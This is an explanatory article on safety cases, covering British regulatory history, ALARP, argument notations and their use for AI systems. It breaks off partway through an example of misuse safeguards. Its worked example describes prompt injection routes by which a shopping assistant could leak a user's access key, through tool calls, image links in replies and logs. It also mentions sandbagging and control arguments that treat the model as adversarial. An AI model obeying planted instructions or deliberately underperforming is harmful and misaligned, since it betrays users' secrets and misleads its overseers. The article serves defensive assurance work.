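# Safety cases for AI systems, and claims that a control rules out a class of failures by design

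## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades, and some AI developers now plan to write them for their most capable models. The argument links a claim about the whole system to the test results, analyses, records or proofs that should support it. Some of that support comes from testing the system and finding no failure. Engineers can also build the system so that a particular failure cannot occur, then argue from its structure instead of its past behaviour. Tests and design arguments justify different conclusions, and a developer can easily claim more than either supports.

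### The definition and its parts

A safety case is usually defined as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". This definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which binds contractors who supply military equipment and services. The 2023 issue, quoted in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, 2024), widens "system" to "product, service or system" and otherwise keeps the wording. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the same definition in 2024 when it began to sketch safety cases for future AI models.

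An argument is structured when a reader can see which statement supports which. As Inge and colleagues describe the practice, the top-level claim is typically that the system is acceptably safe for its context of use. The engineers break it into narrower sub-claims, often in a diagram, until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence to settle. The Ministry of Defence also requires the contractor to argue that the evidence, taken together, is *sufficient* to show safety, so good results alone do not meet the requirement.

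Evidence in a safety case can include more than measurements. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry's guidance for its own project teams, allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information, so an expert's considered opinion can count. The 2007 standard requires contractors to provide more and better evidence as the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances increase. It also requires the evidence to be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument.

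The application is what people use the system for, and the environment is all the outside conditions it meets during that use. For example, a warehouse might have a sound safety case for a forklift truck that moves pallets across a level concrete floor. Using the truck to lift a worker to a high shelf changes the application, and driving it over a wet, sloping yard changes the environment. Either change can invalidate the safety case, even though the truck itself is the same. Similarly, moving an AI model from drafting letters to running a company's payments can invalidate its safety case, even if the model is unchanged.

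The Ministry of Defence defines "system" broadly. A system can include personnel, procedures and facilities as well as equipment and software, so a safety case for the forklift would cover the driver's training as well as the brakes. The contractor continues to maintain the case after delivery, through the life of the contract. If data from service refute part of the case, the contractor has to correct the system and update the argument. The document that people usually call "the safety case" is strictly a safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at one moment.

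### Arguing for safety instead of following a rulebook

A rulebook lists the precautions an operator must take. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives the example of the British power press regulations of 1965, which prohibited using a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule item by item. The Factories Act 1961 instead required employers to fence every dangerous part of their machinery securely, and left them to work out which parts were dangerous and what sort of fence would do. Safety-case regimes carry that approach much further by requiring the operator to find the hazards, choose the precautions and persuade a regulator that they suffice.

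The practice entered British law through nuclear licensing. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, an operator needs a licence to run a nuclear plant, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still enforces such a condition. Its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), does not prescribe a format, but ONR expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

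The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after an explosion in July 1988 on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, led to the deaths of 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Barrell, who headed the new offshore regulator, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) how this went beyond the existing rules for chemical plants on land, which required a company to supply certain information. An offshore operator would have to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator would have to accept or reject the demonstration.

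Wilkinson argues that the operator should do this work because only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse it, and because a regulator cannot be there all the time. He does not regard this as self-regulation, because once the regulator accepts a case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the installation in any other way. The operator has in effect written a rulebook that it must follow.

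Wilkinson's evidence that preparing a safety case improves safety consists mostly of individual examples. While preparing its safety case, one operator of a 1970s platform discovered long stretches of pressure relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Such examples show that writing the argument can expose a hazard nobody had noticed, but not that rulebooks fail. Wilkinson also reports that many people credited the power press rules, backed by active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. The better reason to prefer an argument to a rulebook is that whoever writes a rule has to know the hazard and its remedy in advance, which is hard when the technology is new.

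A safety case can also be a formality. Inge and colleagues, two of whom work in the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation, complain that consultants too often write the case after the product is finished, with little access to its design. The case may then reflect neither the engineering that made the product safe nor the hazards its users face.

### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

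Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from the risk it creates. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, uses water on a staircase as an example in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The risk combines how likely the water is to hurt someone with how bad the injury would be. A control is any measure that removes the hazard or makes harm from it less likely or less severe, such as mending the leak that wets the stairs or fitting a handrail. The residual risk is what remains once all the controls are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

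British law sets the standard for that decision as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may decline a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples of the extremes, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

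The ALARP test differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution and *B* the money value of the harm it would prevent. In an ordinary analysis, the precaution is justified only when *B* is greater than *C*. Under ALARP, the employer must adopt it unless *C* is greater than *k* × *B*, where *k* is some number above 1. A guard that costs £300,000 and prevents £200,000 worth of harm fails the ordinary test, but ALARP may still require it. HSE fixes no value for *k*, and lets the permitted disproportion rise with the size of the initial risk. The formula therefore shows only that the test favours precautions, and someone must still judge how strongly it does so in each case.

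A system that is "safe" in the sense used in the definition of a safety case can still hurt people. The Ministry of Defence considers a system safe when the contractor has demonstrated that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable and at least tolerable, and that it meets any specific safety rules that apply.

### Removing the hazard before reducing the risk

When a risk is too high, engineers rank the possible controls. The Ministry of Defence tells contractors to eliminate the hazard first. If they can't, they should use engineered measures that reduce the risk, and only then measures that depend on human factors. HSE's *Using personal protective equipment (PPE) to control risks at work* gives a similar ranking with more steps, from elimination first to protective equipment as the last resort.

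For example, the US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes removing a fire hazard from a chemical process by replacing a flammable solvent with water. The plant then needs no system to keep that solvent from burning, so there is none to maintain or test.

Reduction leaves the hazard in place and puts safeguards around it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of a nuclear plant that issues protective equipment to people who work with a harmful chemical it cannot remove. The chemical is as harmful as before, and the equipment protects people only while it works and they wear it. A hazard that stays in place can also do harm when nobody is using it. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India stored a large amount of methyl isocyanate, a toxic and extremely flammable liquid,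 as an intermediate for its products. In December 1984 the chemical escaped and killed thousands of people, although the National Research Council notes that the plant was not making methyl isocyanate at the time. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had already argued for removing hazards in "What you don't have, can't leak", a lecture published in 1978 that the National Research Council credits with launching the idea of inherently safer design.

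Often, though, engineers can only reduce a risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill because radioactive material is central to what the plant does. Even when engineers can eliminate a hazard, others may remain. Replacing a solvent with water removes one fire hazard, but the process may still run at high pressure or use another chemical that is toxic. HSE tells its inspectors that nobody can eliminate all risk from an activity without stopping it. Engineers can therefore truthfully say they have eliminated a hazard even though the system still carries some risk.

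### Test reports and system cards

A safety case sets out the steps of an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and a critic can challenge each step. A test report records only what the testers did and what happened. Suppose a test report shows that a lift's brake held in all of 500 trials. To conclude that the lift is safe in a particular hospital, someone has to argue that the trials covered the loads and wear the brake will meet, that maintenance staff will keep it in the condition tested, and that other controls deal with the doors, the cable and the power supply. The safety case contains all of these steps, and the test report supplies evidence for one. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft. They attribute aircraft safety to engineering decisions throughout development, with testing as one step among many.

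A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing the model's test results, its known risks and the developer's precautions. It can contain much evidence, and Feakins and colleagues count it among the places where developers already do part of a risk assessment. Some cards also include some argument. But a card usually describes a model that many customers will build into their own products, whereas a safety case concerns a particular system in a particular setting. If a model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests in a test, a reader of its card still needs reasons to think that the test resembles real use and that a 2 per cent failure rate is tolerable where the model will run.

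### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. It produces answers by making these predictions over and over. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program for running code. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is done.

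In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward all recent invoices to an outside address. The user's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text in one long input, and nothing in that input guarantees that the model will obey only the user. The attacker only has to send an email, and doesn't need a password or access to the user's computer.

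In safety engineering terms, the hazard is an agent that reads strangers' text and can also send private files elsewhere. Training the model to ignore instructions planted in that text reduces the risk. Removing the agent's ability to send anything out removes that route to harm, but also stops it from answering the user's mail.

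## How the argument runs from top-level claim to evidence

A safety case diagram usually puts the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Engineers use the same kind of diagram to argue that a system is secure or reliable, and call all such arguments assurance cases. The international standard from IEEE (2022) specifies what the structure must contain but does not require a particular notation. Most authors use either Goal Structuring Notation or Claims, Arguments and Evidence.

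### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which uses an invented factory press as its running example. (The SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, an English association.)

Every claim in a GSN diagram is a *goal*, drawn as a rectangle. The top goal for the press is that it is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant. *Contexts* beside the goal point to documents that define the press, its operation and the plant. Below the goal, a *strategy* describes how narrower goals support it. One strategy for the press is to address every operating hazard the engineers have identified, and the other is to show that the press complies with the applicable standards and regulations. For example,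 the plunger might trap the operator's hands, so one of the narrower goals is that the engineers have sufficiently mitigated that hazard.

A *solution*, at the bottom of the diagram, is a reference to an item of evidence. For example, to address the hazard of hands getting caught in the drive machinery, the engineers claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and they cite an inspection report as the solution.

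GSN has two further elements. An *assumption* is a statement the author deliberately leaves without support, for example, that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. A *justification* gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or a strategy. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them, but a justification applies only at that point.

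The working group warns against several common mistakes. One is a "leap of faith", such as connecting the safety cage directly to the claim that the press is safe, so that the reader cannot see which hazard the cage deals with or whether there are others. Another is hiding a claim inside a strategy. A strategy only describes how the goals fit together, so a reader should be able to delete every strategy from the diagram without changing the argument. The strategy "Argument over all hazards", for example, can easily conceal a claim that the list of hazards is complete, which is then left without evidence.

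### Claims, Arguments and Evidence

The British firm Adelard developed the other notation, CAE. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". An argument describes the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence is a reference to a report or other document. These correspond to GSN's goal, strategy and solution. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) finds the notations similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. But he observes that people using CAE put more effort into the written justification of each step, while people using GSN put more into the structure.

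Both notations let an author leave a step unexplained if it seems obvious. Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, objects that readers may then supply different reasons for the step, and so approve the same diagram without having agreed on the argument.

CAE also has a small set of standard steps, called building blocks, which Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived from a study of real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, list five:

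- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to an equivalent thing, for example from a test copy of a system to the real one.
- Calculation derives a claim from other claims, often by arithmetic.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence directly beneath it.

Each block is sound only under certain conditions. Decomposition works when the property carries over from the parts to the whole, and Rushby gives examples where it does and does not. If no component of a program can generate a runtime error, an author may be able to conclude that the program cannot either. But showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. Sometimes the claims about the parts must differ from the claim about the whole. For example, a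 system meets a time limit of 10 milliseconds if its three stages take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and passing work between them adds at most 1 millisecond in total.

### Toulmin's model of argument

Both notations draw on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who in the 1950s analysed everyday arguments that fall short of proof. In one of his examples, Peterson is a Swede, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The conclusion is the *claim*. The *grounds*, or data, are that Peterson is a Swede, and the *warrant* is the generalisation about Swedes, which connects the grounds to the claim. "Almost certainly" is a *qualifier*. The argument might also have *backing* for its warrant, such as census figures. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance that would undermine the argument, such as Peterson having trained at a Catholic seminary.

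Toulmin's claim and grounds became the claims and evidence of a safety case, and his warrant became the reasoning that connects them. Rushby compares the rebuttal to an assumption in reverse, because it states when the argument fails rather than what must hold for it to succeed. Toulmin's qualifier has no counterpart in a safety case, and a GSN author draws the same arrow whether the narrower goals guarantee the broader one or only suggest it. Rushby thinks authors should mark which it is at every step.

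Writers on safety cases disagree about how useful Toulmin's model is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats the model's elements as still crucial, because most safety arguments can only make their conclusions probable. Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence. Toulmin had in mind subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises, and he gave up the logician's separation between whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Rushby argues that engineers should keep this separation, because their doubts are mostly about facts. It also lets one reviewer check the reasoning while a specialist checks the facts.

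### From a vague claim to a precise one

Suppose a user gives an AI shopping assistant links to some product pages and asks it to order the best product from the user's usual shop. Ordinary software downloads the pages and passes their text to a language model, along with the user's request and the secret access key to the user's account at the shop. The model writes an order that includes the key, and a tool sends the order to the shop. The user has approved only the shop's ordering address to receive the key. But anyone who can write on one of the product pages can plant a prompt injection there that tells the model to send the key somewhere else.

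The developer might claim that "the assistant keeps users' secrets secure". Nobody could say what evidence would prove this wrong. The SCSC working group lists words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "normal" that have almost no meaning in a claim until the author defines them, and advises authors to check whether they can really justify an "all" or an "every". It does accept "acceptably safe" in a top goal, on the ground that the argument below will spell out what the phrase means. For the assistant, the developer can spell it out immediately:

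> Version 3.2 of the assistant, with the tools and settings it had at release, sends the user's access key to an unapproved address in fewer than one in a million of the tasks customers give it in the six months after release.

This wording specifies the system, the setting, the harm, the threshold and the period, and the argument could go wrong if any were missing. The version number matters because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. The assistant's developer would therefore have to fix the version of the underlying model too.

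The setting matters because a rate per task depends on which tasks customers give the assistant. If one product page in ten contains a prompt injection, the assistant will leak more keys than if one in ten thousand does. The claim covers the tasks customers give the assistant during the six months, so it also covers any new tricks attackers invent in that time.

The harm also needs a definition. Here, "sends the key" includes sending it encoded or in pieces, as long as the recipient could reconstruct it. Without that definition, the developer could count only exact copies and miss the attacks a careful thief would use.

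A threshold lets a reader work out what the developer is asking people to accept. If customers give the assistant 100,000 tasks a day, it will carry out about 18 million in six months, and a rate just below the threshold would mean about 18 leaked keys. Someone still has to decide whether that is tolerable. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that authors who claimed a system was no worse than some baseline often gave no numerical threshold and did not establish how safe the baseline was.

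The argument expires when the six-month period ends, and the developer would then have to check that the evidence still applies before making the claim again.

### Splitting the claim by route

The key can leave the assistant by several routes, so the developer can split the claim into one sub-claim for each. The most obvious route is an outbound tool call, in which the model uses the ordering tool to send the key to an attacker's address.

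The key could also leak through the model's reply to the user, which is a less obvious route. The reply could include a link to an image, with the key written into the image's web address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the key to the attacker's server as part of that address.

The key can also leak through the logs. Suppose the developer logs every task and sends the logs to an outside company that looks for faults. If a log contains the key, a company the user never approved will receive it.

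| Sub-claim | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound tool calls carry the key to an unapproved address | Fewer than 5 tasks in 10 million | A proof that the tool's code refuses every address except the shop's, and a check that the installed code is the code in the proof |
| Replies to the user carry it to an unapproved address | Fewer than 3 tasks in 10 million | Results from test tasks with prompt injections planted in the pages |
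| Logs carry it to an unapproved address | Fewer than 2 tasks in 10 million | A review of the code that deletes the key from each record, and a search of the records from a trial |
| The key has no other route to an unapproved address | None | A map of every connection out of the system, and a recording of network traffic during the trial |

If the last sub-claim is true, every leak uses at least one of the three routes. Writing P for the share of tasks in which something happens, the developer can then calculate:

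P(leak) ≤ P(tool call) + P(reply) + P(logs) < (5 + 3 + 2) / 10,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000

The calculation holds even if the routes are not independent. If one prompt injection makes the key leave by two routes in the same task, the sum counts that task twice, which can only make the total too high. The developer has to divide the limit among the routes, however. If each sub-claim allowed one task in a million, together they would show only that the assistant leaks the key in fewer than three tasks in a million.

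The tool-call sub-claim has a limit above zero to allow for tasks in which the tool does not work as designed, perhaps because someone installed it wrongly on one of the servers. When the tool works as designed, it refuses every unapproved address, so no key leaves through a tool call.

The calculation depends entirely on the last sub-claim, that the argument covers every way the key could leak. If the assistant sent a report containing the model's whole input to the company that wrote part of its software whenever it crashed, it could leak the key in one task in a thousand even if the sub-claims about tool calls, replies and logs were all true.

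Completeness is also hard to support. A recording of network traffic shows only the routes the assistant used during the trial, so the crash report would appear only if the assistant crashed. A map shows only the connections the engineers knew about when they drew it. The engineers could strengthen the sub-claim by changing the system, for example by blocking all outgoing traffic from the server except through three points they have examined. The user's browser would still be outside that barrier, so the reply needs its own sub-claim.

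If the evidence does not support the claimed limit, the working group advises weakening the lowest claim until the evidence supports it, then revising every claim above it. For example, if the tests on replies support only a rate below 3 tasks in 100,000, the developer could claim only that the assistant leaks the key in fewer than about 31 tasks in a million. Nearly all of that total comes from the replies, so a better proof about the ordering tool would barely change it.

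### When the sub-claims guarantee the parent claim

In a *deductive* step, the parent claim must be true if all its sub-claims are true. In an *inductive* step, the sub-claims make the parent claim more likely, but it could still be false. The top-level claim about the assistant follows from its four sub-claims by simple arithmetic, so that step is deductive. Without the sub-claim about completeness, it would be inductive.

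*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that every step from one claim to another be deductive in the finished case. It also recommends that an author who argues over a list of hazards, components or routes include a separate claim that the list is complete, with its own evidence. A GSN author can do the same by making completeness a goal. In the working group's introductory example, however, the statement that the engineers have identified all credible hazards is an assumption, which by definition has no support, so the argument is left with an acknowledged gap.

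Rushby argues that steps should be deductive because any reasonable inductive step has something missing. Suppose the sub-claims *p*₁ to *p*ₙ suggest a claim *c* but do not entail it. There should be some further statement *a* that, together with the sub-claims, would entail *c*. If nobody can imagine such a statement, the step is a bad argument. If the author knows what *a* is, the author should add it. If the author does not know, nobody can estimate how much doubt the step contains, because the doubt is about an unidentified statement.

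One objection is that the list of conditions never ends. The law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature holds only if nothing rigid encases the bar, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. Similarly, someone could photograph the user's screen while it showed the key, and a critic could always think of another route. On this view, every step is, strictly speaking, inductive. Rushby concedes that engineers can never exclude a condition they have not thought of, but he replies that calling the step inductive gives a reviewer nothing definite to check, whereas stating that the list is complete gives the reviewer a claim to test by looking for an exception.

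Rushby's reply is persuasive in the assistant example. A reviewer who reads that the key has no other route has a reason to ask about crash reports, while one who reads only that three sub-claims "support" the parent claim has no particular reason to. The crash report would be a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim or its support. But a deductive step moves doubt into the claim about completeness without reducing the total doubt in the case. A reader impressed by the arithmetic may forget that the completeness claim rests on a map and a recording.

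Rushby accepts that the lowest step of the argument, from evidence to claim, is always inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two claims at this step. The measured claim describes the evidence, for example that no reply leaked the key in 10,000 test tasks. The useful claim states what the evidence means, here that replies will leak the key in fewer than 3 in 10 million tasks in real use. To get from the measured claim to the useful one, the developer has to argue that the test pages resemble the pages customers will choose, and that 10,000 tasks are enough.

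Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss, which comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

[P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)] / [P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*)]

A value near 0 means that the evidence hardly discriminates. If replies leak the key at the limit of 3 in 10 million, the chance of seeing no leak in 10,000 tasks is about 99.7 per cent. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance is still about 97 per cent. The measure is then about 0.014, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish an acceptable assistant from one ten times worse. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating such figures for a whole case, and think rough judgements of low, medium and high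 are often enough.

Each step in the case needs its own justification. Arithmetic justifies adding up the routes, but it can't establish whether the test pages are realistic. Realistic test pages, in turn, would not show that searching the logs can find a key that the model has written in code. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose putting these justifications in a separate confidence argument, linked to the relevant points in the safety argument, so that the main argument stays readable. Rushby doubts that this helps when the step itself is inductive, because nobody can tell when an author has given enough extra reasons.

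### Types of claim, argument and evidence for AI

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues at Australia's national science agency published a classification of the parts of an AI safety case, based on their review, and templates for combining those parts. They divide claims into three main types. An *assertion-based* claim is that a system is acceptably safe, or at least as safe as some other system. A *constrained* claim is that it is safe within stated limits, such as when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. A *capability-limited* claim is that the system cannot do a particular thing.

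Capability-limited claims are either *control-based* or *intrinsic*. In a control-based claim, the limit comes from the design around the model, such as software that runs only tools on an approved list. In an intrinsic claim, the limit comes from the model itself, which may lack some knowledge or may have learned in training to refuse certain requests. If a separate filter refuses the requests, the claim is control-based.

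Types of argument in safety cases include *demonstrative* arguments, which rely on several layers of protection, and *comparative* arguments, which rely on a baseline. *Risk-based* arguments compare an estimated risk with a threshold or appeal to a risk-management framework. *Causal* arguments explain why a failure happened and why it should not happen again. *Normative* arguments appeal to compliance with standards, and *capability-oriented* arguments support capability-limited claims.

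Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven types and deliberately allow them to overlap. *Empirical* evidence comes from tests and user studies, *comparative* evidence from benchmarks, and *operational* evidence from records of real use. *Model-based* evidence is a calculation of risk, and *expert-derived* evidence is structured professional judgement. *Formal* evidence consists of mathematical proofs and similar analyses of a system, and *mechanistic* evidence concerns how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

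In these terms, design arguments and test results usually belong in different places:

| | Design argument | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | Control-based | Assertion-based, constrained or intrinsic |
| Type of argument | Capability-oriented | Comparative or risk-based |
| Reasoning | Deductive | Inductive or statistical |
| Main evidence | Formal, with expert review of the design | Empirical or comparative |
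| Example from the assistant | The ordering tool refuses every address except the shop's | No reply leaked the key in 10,000 test tasks |

Some of the paper's own examples fit less neatly. Lee and colleagues' example of deductive reasoning is that an AI system with no external network access cannot exfiltrate sensitive data (send it out without permission). This follows only if data can leave solely through the system's own network connection. An assistant with no network access could still write the key into an image link, and the user's browser would send it. The example therefore needs the same claim as the assistant's safety case, that every route has been covered.

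They also classify intrinsic arguments as deductive, although one of their examples is that training makes a model refuse disallowed requests "across tested scenarios". If the evidence is the model's behavior in those scenarios, extending the claim to untested scenarios is inductive. This can be hard to see from the claim's wording, because "the assistant cannot send the key elsewhere" could describe either a tool that rejects other addresses or a model that has so far declined to use them.

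A claim about a control outside the model may also depend on test results. Suppose the developer of the assistant adds a second language model that reads every outgoing message and blocks any that contain the key. A claim about this filter would be control-based, but the second model might fail to recognise a key written in an unfamiliar code, so the developer would have to run tests to estimate how often that happens.

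## The arguments developers make for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, cannot foresee most of the products that will contain them. Customers use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and run agents. The developer therefore cannot name what must be protected and list the ways protection might fail, as the developer of the shopping assistant could with its secret. Safety arguments for frontier models have instead focused on what the model can do, and on a few harms serious enough to matter in almost any use, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

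### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Much of this work builds on *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which defines a safety case more narrowly than the Ministry of Defence does. Under this definition, the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below some threshold, for example 0.1 per cent. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

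They sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- *Inability*: the model could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- *Control*: the model could not cause it with the existing safeguards in place. (This sense of "control" is narrower than the safety engineer's.)
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause it, but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
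- *Deference*: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that the model is safe.

To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer asks a red team, people who attack the system on the developer's behalf, to work out how someone could use the model to cause one. The red team then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of causing the catastrophe could also do. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks done well. The developer must also argue that the red team's ideas were about as good as a real attacker's. This is difficult because users can build software around a model that makes it more capable, and no red team will find the best version. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest tracking advances in such software and reassessing the model when they occur.

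A control argument has the same pattern, except that the red team has to get past the safeguards. In some control arguments, developers assume that the model is working against them and try to show that the safeguards would still stop it.

To argue that a model is trustworthy, the developer tests it in a wide variety of circumstances and claims that it will behave the same way in use. But users may collectively put far more effort into breaking the model than the testers did, and an input too rare to come up in testing may still come up in use.

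Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect developers to argue first from inability, then from control, trustworthiness and finally deference as models become more capable. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, agree that early cases will mostly argue inability, which has relatively well-established methods. They warn that the alternatives have no such methods, that nobody has yet tried them under real conditions, and that models will be more dangerous by the time developers depend on them.

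At least one developer can no longer plausibly argue that its model is incapable of a serious cyberattack. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. To argue that Astra is safe, OpenAI therefore has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour. Inability arguments may still work for weaker models and for other harms.

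### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument about cyberattacks in CAE notation. Developers were already testing models for dangerous abilities and releasing them when the results looked reassuring, and the template makes the reasoning behind that practice explicit. Its main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk, because Goemans, Buhl and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk.

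A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, a person with some technical background but no expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person's performance to that of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The paper advises developers to examine at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. It argues that an AI model that cannot help even with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

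That inference is open to doubt, because a model might be poor at guiding a beginner and still save an expert weeks of work, or let an existing group attack many more targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by calling for more research on attacks that become larger or more frequent without becoming more skilled.

**Proxy tasks.** Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so the template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can find vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only an internet search to help them. However, volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers, and evaluators under commercial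 pressure may be tempted to choose challenges that the model does badly on.

Developers can base their arguments on evaluation results. Evaluators can run the model as an agent, with or without human help, to cover attackers skilled enough to build their own agent. They can also give the model to volunteers and measure how much it improves their performance, which shows whether it directly helps beginners.

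Suppose non-experts solve 4 of 40 challenges by themselves, apprentices solve 14, and non-experts with the model solve 7. The model has helped the non-experts but has not brought them up to the apprentices' level, so the result is consistent with the developer's claim.

A low score might instead mean that the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full abilities. To rule this out, they would have to show that they had given it suitable tools, improved their prompts and fine-tuned it until further effort brought little gain. Even then, a hostile state might have a private collection of vulnerabilities that would be better training material than anything the evaluators had. The authors suggest setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for this. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but think it very unlikely that the models of 2024 were capable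 of it.

The final steps of the argument go back up the diagram. The model scored below the apprentices, so it lacks the skills that the challenges measure. It therefore cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice-level attacker on real infrastructure. If the same holds for the other risk models, the model poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks.

Each of these steps depends on a further claim, such as that the challenges resemble real attacks or that the list of risk models is adequate. The paper supports some of these claims with expert opinion and leaves others as assumptions, including that sandbagging and weak effort by the evaluators are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. It describes uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind. The scores are the easiest part of the argument to check,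 but a critic could accept all of them and still reject the conclusion by disputing one of these other claims.

The template deals separately with novel attacks, for which nobody can write a test in advance. The developer offers evidence that it monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it discovers one, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note two defeaters. The harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

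### An example case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant for which an inability argument fails, because it could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check its inputs and outputs for harmful text. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and pays people to report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards). It must then show that, with these measures in place, the assistant increases expected harm by less than a threshold amount.

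The developer first measures how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer lets red-team members keep their accounts but adds time to their scores whenever they would have been banned. A second red team tries to bypass the identity checks, and its results indicate how much time to add.

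These times feed into a calculation of annual risk:

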